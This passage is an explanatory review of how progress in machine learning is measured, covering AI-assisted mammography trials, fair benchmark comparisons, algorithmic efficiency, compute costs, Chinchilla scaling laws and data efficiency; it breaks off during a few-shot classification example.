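The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, and the others come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The panel also reports that the program reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

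AusDoc's headline overstates the trial's result. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the program, but the difference was between about 82 women with the program and 93 without it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers designed the trial to show that the program was not meaningfully worse than a second radiologist, and it did.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With the program, it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the program had found the additional cancers but left the interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

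This matters because some tumors grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Finding more of these raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would provide stronger evidence, because interval and advanced cancers should eventually become rarer if the program finds dangerous tumors earlier.

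Earlier results from the same trial show how much such figures can change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the program and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

MASAI is good evidence that image recognition had become useful in a demanding job by 2021. It also provides evidence about care that Fang et al. could not, because a higher score on a set of eye scans does not guarantee better care. But the trial's results depend on the network, the rule for assigning a second reader, how radiologists react to marked spots and the skill of Swedish radiologists. A better network might change little if radiologists ignored it. A better rule might save work even with the same network. The trial also had no group that used an older program, so it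 cannot show whether such programs are improving quickly or slowly.

### Two versions of the same program

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the commercial program used in MASAI, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening program. Radiologists had read these mammograms without the program's help between 2009 and 2018. They had found 737 cancers, and another 200 had appeared as interval cancers. The newer version, 2.1, became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's final results came out.

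| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| AUC, all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| All examinations with a score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |

For cancers that the radiologists had found, the update more than halved the rate of ranking errors. The older version ranked a random examination without such a cancer above a random one with it about 5.1% of the time, and the newer version did so 2.4% of the time.

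The newer version did no better on the interval cancers. It raised 23 of them to a score of 10 and lowered 24 from 10. Because an AUC is an average over all the cancers, the published figures also allow a rough estimate for interval cancers alone, about 0.76 for the old version and 0.75 for the new one. The whole improvement in the AUC for all cancers came from those that the radiologists had already caught.

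The update could still be useful. Under MASAI's rule, examinations with higher scores go to a second radiologist, so fewer of these cancers would depend on one person's judgement. But although the program came closer to matching two radiologists, it made no visible progress on the cancers they had missed. Some interval cancers were probably too small to see at the time of screening, or had not started to grow, so nobody knows how much room for improvement was left. The newer version also gave a score of 10 to 31.4% of the radiologists' false alarms, up from 25.2%.

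The comparison cannot show what caused the gain, because ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, had changed both the architecture and the training data, adding mammograms from more clinics and more makers of mammography machines. All the Norwegian mammograms came from one type of Siemens machine, so these results would not show any benefit of the added data for other machines.

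## What produced the gains: new methods, computing power or tuning

Researchers have two ways to find out whether a better score came from a better method, more computing power, more data or more careful tuning. They can rerun old and new methods under equal conditions, so that any remaining difference comes from the methods. Or they can fit a statistical model to results from many years to estimate how much each cause contributed to the gain.

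*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) treats a network's accuracy as a function of its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its training recipe, and noise, including the luck of picking the best of many runs. Most papers on a new architecture compare it with scores from older papers, whose networks were often trained with a weaker recipe. In those cases, some of the gain credited to the new architecture comes from the better recipe.

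### Old methods under equal conditions

Metric learning trains a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures of the same class end up close together. Image search and face recognition use it to find the nearest match. One of the classic methods, the contrastive loss of 2006, is

[dₚ − mₚ]₊ + [mₙ − dₙ]₊

where dₚ is the distance between two pictures of the same class, dₙ is the distance between two pictures of different classes, and mₚ and mₙ are thresholds. The symbol [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise, so the network pays a penalty when matching pictures are too far apart or different ones too close. Later papers proposed many other losses, and often claimed more than twice the accuracy of this one.

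Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of these comparisons were unfair. One widely cited paper used a ResNet-50, while its competitors used the weaker GoogLeNet. Most papers chose their settings using scores on the test pictures. Many also copied very low scores for the old losses, and some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that implemented the losses badly.

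Musgrave and colleagues then gave 14 methods the same network and 50 attempts each at finding good settings, without using the test pictures. They averaged the results of ten training runs for each method. The table shows, for some of the methods, how often the picture nearest to a given one was of the same class.

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | – | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
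| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The contrastive loss had the highest score of all 14 methods on the bird images. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend from 2006 to 2019 as a relatively flat line. That is slightly too harsh, since ArcFace made 20% fewer errors than the contrastive loss on cars and 11% fewer on products, but these are very small gains for 13 years of work.

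The experiment kept the network fixed, so it did not measure progress in the networks themselves. Replacing GoogLeNet with the network that Musgrave and colleagues used raised the bird score by ten points before any metric learning. Even the ranking of the two oldest losses, contrastive and triplet, seems to depend on the setup. Musgrave and colleagues found the triplet loss worse on the bird and car datasets, but Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, found it better on the same datasets.

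Researchers could not establish whether there had been progress in pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster while keeping most of its accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) tried to compare the methods in 81 papers. The papers used 195 different combinations of dataset and architecture, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 of them. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one.

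Blalock and colleagues found that many pruning methods shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. But later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones in the published results, and some researchers had rediscovered ideas from the 1980s. Pruning also generally helped less than switching to a better architecture. Readers cannot tell from the published papers whether the field has advanced a lot or hardly at all.

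### Retraining a network from 2015

ResNet won the ImageNet contest in 2015, and researchers have used it as a standard of comparison since. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (*Revisiting ResNets*, 2021) and Wightman and colleagues retrained it with modern recipes. The number in a model's name, as in ResNet-50, is its number of layers.

| Network | Older recipe | Modern recipe | Modern recipe and two small design changes |
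|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Wightman and colleagues) | 75.3% | 80.4% | – |
| ResNet-200 (Bello and colleagues) | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.4% |

Bello and colleagues added the changes one at a time. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct label slightly below 100%, added 1.3 points of accuracy. Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added 1.5. Training for longer lowered accuracy by half a point because the network overfitted, and it helped only when combined with other changes that prevented overfitting. Better training accounted for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained, and changes to the network's design accounted for the rest.

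The new recipe for ResNet-50 also used more computing power, with 600 passes through the training pictures instead of 90, but that does not fully explain the gain. Wightman and colleagues also tried a recipe with 100 passes over smaller pictures, which by a rough calculation needs little more than half the computation of the original recipe. With it, ResNet-50 reached 78.1%, almost three points above the original score.

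The new recipe also improved the network's accuracy on images outside the original ImageNet test. The retrained ResNet-50 scored 68.7% on ImageNetV2, the set of newly collected photographs. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier networks predicts 69.0% for a network with the same ImageNet score, so nearly all the expected gain carried over.

These results count against the claim that new architectures produced most of the gains after 2015. PNASNet-5, a leading network of 2018, scored 82.9%, 7.6 points above the original ResNet-50. A better training recipe alone closed about two thirds of that gap. PNASNet-5 might also have improved with a newer recipe, but Wightman and colleagues warn that using one recipe for every network would not make the comparison fair, because each architecture has its own best recipe. When they trained the larger ResNet-152 with a recipe tuned for ResNet-50,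 it scored 81.8%, and adjusting the recipe raised this to 82.4%.

But the results don't count against progress. The old ResNet design did better because researchers had learned how to train it, much as in the eye disease contest. Many of the training techniques, such as blending two training pictures into one, came into use after ResNet, and they are new methods as much as a new arrangement of layers is. The metric-learning result is much worse news for its field, because the old method did about as well as the new ones once it was properly tuned.

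### Less computation for the same accuracy

Another way to measure progress in methods is to compare how much computation networks need to reach a fixed accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as the target, which they measured as 79.1%. For each network, they multiplied the arithmetic operations needed per picture by the number of pictures per pass and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet.

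| Network | Fewer passes | Less computation per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

The computation needed fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient at the original rate of Moore's law, the trend for computer chips. The computation needed to reach ResNet-50's accuracy halved about every 17 months, so the pace doesn't seem to depend much on the accuracy level chosen.

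Most of the apparent slowdown after 2014 in the table depends on how long AlexNet was trained. The computation needed halved about every 11 months up to GoogLeNet and every 18 months after it. But Hernandez and Brown note that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If training had stopped there, the total reduction would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44, and the halving time up to GoogLeNet would have been about 15 months.

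EfficientNet needed only about four passes through the training set to match AlexNet, but each pass covered all 1.28 million photographs. The table therefore shows that later networks needed fewer passes, not that they could have learned from fewer photographs.

The factor of 44 could be too low as a measure of progress in methods. Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the newer networks for AlexNet's accuracy, and could not count the earlier progress that made that accuracy possible. However, the factor compares numbers of operations, which do not translate directly into training time. Bello and colleagues found that their revised ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets of similar accuracy on Google's TPU chips.

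Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model of ImageNet accuracy to computing power, data and methods, then used Shapley values to divide the credit among them. A Shapley value is a cause's average contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. For example, if more computing power alone would cut the error from 40% to 30%, new methods alone would cut it to 32%, and both together would cut it to 20%, then computing power contributes 10 points when added first and 12 when added second. Its share is the average, 11 points, and new methods get the other 9.

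By this measure, methods mattered about as much as computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a later study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, attributes 25–70% of the gains to methods, 30–55% to computing power and 10–30% to data. Better methods mostly helped networks make better use of computation rather than data, which is consistent with the complaint that models improved without learning much more from each example.

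Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that new methods halved the computation needed every nine months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months gives a factor of about 650, while every 25 months gives a factor of 10. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is well within the range implied by that interval. Methods improved according to both studies, but the speed is still very uncertain.

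### The cost of a lower error

New methods reduce the computing power needed to match earlier levels of accuracy. But Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that exceeding the best existing accuracy would soon become too expensive. They cite AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips for five or six days, and Noisy Student, which seven years later trained on about 1,000 of Google's chips for six days.

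In theory, error typically falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. If the network has to grow in proportion to the data, it also needs at least four times as many parameters. The computation needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of at least 16, or 2⁴.

To find the actual figure, they searched 1,058 papers for results that included computing details, and plotted each network's ImageNet error against its computation, with both on logarithmic scales. The line had a slope of −0.11, which means that

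computation ∝ (1 / error)⁹

Halving the error would therefore take 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so the factor could be from 128 to about 15,000. Computation explained 43% of the variation between networks, and the remaining 57% could have other causes.

Thompson and colleagues then projected that cutting ImageNet error to 5% would take 10¹⁹ billion operations and cost about $100 billion, compared with about $1 million for the best result at the time, an error of 11.5%. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and argued that the field would need far more efficient methods.

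The projected increase of 100,000 times matches an exponent of about 14 rather than 9. Thompson and colleagues got the higher exponent from a different measure, the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the training time. With an exponent of 9, cutting the error from 11.5% to 5%, a factor of 2.3, would multiply the cost by 2.3⁹, or about 1,800, bringing it to roughly $2 billion. The choice between two reasonable measures therefore changes the projected cost by a factor of more than 50. An alternative formula, which they thought fit the past about equally well, gives $10¹⁹.

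The projection also assumes the methods and hardware of 2020. Thompson and colleagues separately estimated that three years of improvements in methods helped as much as a tenfold increase in computation. If that rate had continued for six years, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 100 by 2026, to $1 billion under the steeper exponent or about $20 million under the exponent of 9, even without cheaper chips.

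The projection concerns an error rate, not a date, although people sometimes quote it as a forecast for 2025. By then, no classifier had a recorded error near 5%, and the best result was OmniVec's 7.6%. This is weak evidence for Thompson and colleagues' argument because 5% was a poor target. ImageNet's wrong labels alone would give a classifier that identified every photograph correctly an error of about 8%. On photographs whose original label was valid, EfficientNet-L2 already had an error of 4.2% in 2020. The record therefore cannot show whether computing costs would have stopped further progress.

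The wider prediction that computing costs would soon hold back deep learning has held up poorly so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Companies paid for this growth, and the models improved greatly. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress depended heavily on computing power, but they underestimated how much of it companies would buy.

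### Language models

For language models, estimates of progress in methods are larger and even harder to interpret. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a model built with 2023 methods could match one built with 2012 methods using about 1/22,000 of the computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible for the gain.

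They trained small models with and without certain improvements and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold saving overall, but combining all the changes gave only a 7.9-fold saving. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested raised the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

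The explanation they propose is that some inventions save more as models get bigger. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, compares all the words in a passage with one another. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives this estimate:

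- The transformer saved a factor of 352.
- Researchers also learned to increase the training text in step with the size of the model, which saved a factor of 3.7.
- All the other changes together saved a factor of 2.6.

Multiplying these factors gives about 3,400 (Gundlach and colleagues report 3,360). The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. At very small computing budgets, the total gain was only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same decade.

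Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to the models in use in 2023, which had billions. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap, but the two main items still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the curves by 25%. They did not experiment with better training data, which Dwarkesh Patel credits with much of the recent progress.

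The total of 3,360 is consistent with the older estimate of 22,000, which was imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the older estimate's halving time as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. A factor of 3,360 over 11 years means halving about every 11 months, which is within that interval. The disagreement is over whether small developers benefited nearly as much as large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the benefits depended on scale and models an extreme version, in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough computing power to use it.

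Measured progress depends just as much on which models are used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all contain the same additional improvement, which doubles their efficiency at every size. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow after the first model when compared with ordinary transformers. No new method is introduced during the series, so a steady rise in measured efficiency does not prove that researchers are steadily inventing new methods.

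*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Researchers can use this scale to estimate how much less computation newer models need to reach the same general ability, not only the same loss. But the estimates remain very uncertain. Those cited in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3 to 60 for the factor by which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year.

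For the best models, computing power seems to have mattered more than methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training computation. Improvements shared across the industry made that computation 7.5 times as effective. Developers' own techniques also made a difference, sometimes a large one. Methods mattered more for smaller models.

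### New ideas and the pace of improvement

The rate of improvement and the rate of new ideas can therefore differ for years. Metric learning produced many new loss functions but little improvement. Language models improved quickly between 2017 and 2023, yet one invention from the start of that period accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. If an idea becomes more valuable as computers grow, the field can keep improving steadily long after the idea appears. A shortage of new ideas might then go unnoticed until spending on computers stopped rising, and both sources of improvement would weaken together.

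These studies contain no good evidence that such a shortage has begun. Image recognition had no single source of gains comparable to the transformer. Hernandez and Brown credit at least five improvements for the factor of 44, including better ways to scale networks and automated searches for good designs. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops in 2023, before developers began training language models to reason at length before answering. They cite an estimate that this change helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although the resulting models cost considerably more to run.

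## How error falls as training data grows

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. To draw one, researchers train the same kind of model on, for example, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of a dataset and test each version on the same held-out examples. These curves are the most direct evidence of whether newer methods learn more from each example.

Over much of its length, a typical curve follows a power law:

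error = c / D^b

Here D is the amount of training data, c is a constant, and b sets how steeply the error falls. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction, about 18% when b = 0.28. At that rate, halving the error takes about 12 times as much data (2^(1/0.28)), and halving it again takes about 140 times the original amount.

The power law fails at both ends of the curve. A model with too few examples can only guess, and no amount of data lowers error below the floor set by wrong labels and questions without a single right answer. The law therefore describes the reducible error, which is the part above this floor.

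When error falls as a power law of the amount of training data, progress can seem to slow even if the methods work as well as before. Going from 100 million photographs to 200 million removes the same share of the reducible error as going from one million to two million, but it requires 100 times as many new photographs.

### The first large measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured learning curves for four kinds of task. They trained models on random portions of large datasets, roughly doubling the portion each time, and looked for the best model size for each portion. The experiments used about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents they measured.

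| Task | Measure | b | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet classification | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens (words or parts of words) | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
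| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The last two rows make language look harder than it is. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so the lowest possible loss is well above zero. Hestness and colleagues fitted their curves without subtracting this minimum, which makes b smaller.

The exponent hardly changed with the kind of model. Two quite different designs for predicting words had the same exponent to within about 1%, and so did two designs for speech recognition. Better designs and optimizers lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For example, one optimizer reduced the loss for predicting characters by about 5% at every dataset size. Because the curve is so flat, the older optimizer would need about 1.7 times as much data to make up the difference.

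So newer methods could learn more from each example, and the complaint that learning itself had hardly improved was too strong. But their advantage was a constant factor, and the value of additional examples still declined at the same rate. Hestness and colleagues had found nothing that changed the exponent.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, tested the effect of training on far more photographs than ImageNet has. They pretrained a ResNet-101 on a Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. Software assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. After they fine-tuned the network on ImageNet, it scored 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone.

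This removed less than 8% of the remaining error, though it used about 250 times as many photographs. The exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured implies that 250 times as much ImageNet data would remove about 80%. The comparison is unfair to the Google images, because Sun and colleagues kept the network the same size and stopped pretraining after two months, less than halfway through the planned schedule. Still, it shows how much the value of extra data depends on its source and on whether the network is large enough to use it. The same images improved a ResNet-152 by 3 points on an object-detection test, but improved the smaller ResNet-50 by only 1.87.

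Sun and colleagues concluded that performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that a 2018 study of Instagram pictures found the same pattern. A logarithmic law cannot hold indefinitely, since accuracy would pass 100%, but over a limited range it can look much like a power law. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviewed the evidence and concluded only that power laws are a good candidate, because most studies had not tested them against other formulas.

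Larger collections continued to help after 2017. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Google researchers replaced the 300 million images with nearly 3 billion. The larger collection produced a better model even before training had used 300 million images, so the benefit did not come only from avoiding repeated images.

### How much data would a larger model save?

Larger models usually need less data to reach the same loss, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that size alone won't make deep learning as sample-efficient as people. He calculates that even a model with infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold, while he estimates that the gap in sample efficiency between models and people is thousands to millions of times.

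His calculation uses a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with a perfect model of the text.
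- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data.
- A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the training runs.

The formula is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test its approach. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, but was trained on more than four times as much text. It performed better than Gopher with the same amount of computation.

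The saving from an infinitely large model follows in four steps:

1. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget, doubling the model's size therefore means halving the amount of text.
2. At the best split, known as compute-optimal, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in D. This gives a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
3. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the reducible loss is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
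4. An infinitely large model has no size term, so with D′ tokens its reducible loss is B/D′^b. Setting the two losses equal gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the original exponents, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, the infinite model needs 8.5 times less data. But in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph, refitted the formula and found that these exponents were wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as one of them later confirmed. With the corrected exponents, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, the infinite model needs 7.1 times less data, and halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much text instead of about 11 times.

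Chinchilla itself makes a useful example. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974. An infinitely large model would reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens, a saving of 7.4 times. (The result is not exactly 7.1 because Chinchilla was slightly off the formula's best split.)

Patel's figure of ten is therefore a little high, but the right order of magnitude for a compute-optimal model. But many models are not compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train some models on far more than the optimal 20 or so tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. For a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the corrected formula gives a saving of about 160 times. Most of that saving would come from undoing the developer's choice to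 use extra text instead of extra parameters. Even so, 160 is well below the gap Patel describes.

The biggest assumption in the derivation is that a curve fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters holds for infinitely large ones. The formula also treats the effects of model size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Skaling* and found that the formula's errors are largest when models are very small for their data or, as in this derivation, very large for it.

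They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

This usually predicted the loss of held-out training runs better than the original formula did, often with less than half the error. The saving from an infinite model is still (1 + b/a)^(1/b), because k cancels out when the two losses are equal, but the fitted exponents differ. The table shows this saving for their two collections of training runs.

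| Training runs | Original formula | Formula with k |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, a published collection | 14 times | 7.7 times |
| Their own runs | 8.1 times | 2.7 times |

The better formula gives a smaller saving in both cases. The exact number is very uncertain, but none of these fits suggests that increasing a compute-optimal model's size alone would make it hundreds of times as sample-efficient. The formula describes models that mostly see each piece of text once and learn from it in the usual way, so the derivation doesn't cover what different training methods could do.

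### Common and rare concepts

A very large dataset can also contain few examples of a particular thing. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects vision-language models such as CLIP. The classes in a zero-shot test may already have appeared thousands of times in the pretraining data, so zero-shot classification doesn't necessarily avoid the need for many examples.

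The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, mostly names of objects, and counted how often each one appeared in pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images:

1. They searched the captions for the words that name the concept, after reducing each word to its basic form.
2. They ran an image-tagging model over the pictures to find those that showed the concept.
3. They counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched. This mattered because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

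They then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each equal gain in accuracy on a concept required about ten times as many examples, the "exponential data" of the title. Sun and colleagues had found the same kind of relationship for labelled photographs in 2017, which suggests that learning from captions had not removed the need for ever more data.

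Udandarao and colleagues tested whether accuracy was higher for common concepts only because the training data contained pictures very similar to the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a set of 200 million. Accuracy fell a lot, but the relationship between accuracy and concept frequency remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

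More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the pretraining data. The team collected 130,000 new test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the strongest models, but this is partly because accuracy has more room to rise on a harder test, as with ImageNetV2.

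The study compares different concepts within a dataset, so it does not show how performance on one concept changes as its examples increase. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. Many people who could recognize a snake could not tell a wormsnake from a similar species, however many snakes they had seen. The experiment with generated images makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole pattern, but it may explain some of the slope.

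### Getting more from the same data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, far more slowly than the computation used for pretraining. This gives companies a practical reason to look for better learning curves. Developers can try to choose better data, reuse data, change how models learn from it, or generate more.

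Hestness and colleagues suggested that filtering the data might make error fall faster than the power law. In a random sample, new examples increasingly resemble earlier ones, so a model learns less and less from each. The results for CLIP show how much careful selection might reduce the data needed. If accuracy rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, then going from 10 pictures of a concept to 100 helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million, with 90 new pictures instead of 900,000. But finding those 90 may require searching billions, so a smaller training set does not always mean the developer needed less data overall.

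*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text. After that, the benefit of repetition falls quickly. Four passes over one billion tokens take the same computation as one pass over four billion, so a developer can use nearly three quarters less text without extra computation.

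Kim and colleagues examined how well language models can perform when computation is unlimited but training data is limited to 200 million tokens, a tiny amount. They began with the standard approach of making the model bigger and training it on the same text repeatedly. This soon stopped working because the models overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

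The main remedy was a much stronger penalty on large weights, up to about 30 times the usual setting. Performance then kept improving as models grew, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the standard approach would achieve with 2.09 times as much data. Kim and colleagues also tried ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their outputs. An ensemble of five matched what the standard approach would achieve with 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models raised that figure to 5.17 times.

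These gains required much more computation. Judging from the published settings, each of the five models was trained for about 16 passes over the text. Training the whole ensemble took about 23 times as much computation as training a single 600-million-parameter model for eight passes, and about 11,000 times as much as training a compute-optimal model for one pass. Some of the computation needed to run the ensemble can be avoided, though. The researchers used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on both that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

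The saving stayed above fivefold in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted learning curves to the standard approach and their two improved ones, and all three exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24. Eight years after Hestness and colleagues' study, much better use of the data had again lowered the curve without making it noticeably steeper. However, with only four dataset sizes per curve, the fits could easily fail to show a small change in slope.

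They also report a much larger saving, 17.5 times, for a model that had already completed general pretraining and then studied mathematics. Eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the researchers had tuned the training settings for the eight versions, and the single model used the original settings. One change, using smaller batches of text at each training step, had raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Part of the 17.5-fold saving therefore comes from tuning, which might also have improved the model trained on more data.

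*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) creates additional text from connections between documents. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes, a program finds pairs of related documents in the training text, such as the paper that introduced the transformer and code that implements it. The researchers train a model to write one document of each pair from the other, then apply it to the whole collection to generate new documents. They tested the method by training a 3-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens. They kept computation equal in the comparison, so the benefit they found did not come from longer training, but it does not directly show how many times less data the method would need.

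Kim and colleagues found that a model could outperform its teacher, a model of the same size and design, by training on a mix of the original data and text the teacher generated. Generated text contains no new observations of the world, so ordinary pretraining must leave some of what is in the data unlearned.

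## Tests of learning from few examples

Few-shot tests give a model only a handful of examples of a new class or rule after it has trained on other material, whereas learning curves cover whole training sets. Scores on these tests have risen a great deal since 2016, when Vinyals and colleagues complained that deep learning was bad at learning from few examples. Much of the rise comes from what the models learned beforehand.

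### How the tests work

In an N-way, K-shot test, a model has to tell N new classes apart after seeing K labelled examples of each. One 5-way, 1-shot trial might run like this:

1. The tester picks five classes that the network never trained on and supplies one labelled photograph of each: a crab, a vase, a bus, a guitar and a dalmatian.
2. The network turns each photograph into an embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose these have two: (1, 4) for the crab, (6, 5) for the vase, (8, 1) for the bus, (5, 1) for the guitar and (2, 7) for the dalmatian.
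3. The tester adds an unlabelled photograph of another dalmatian. Its embedding is (3, 6).
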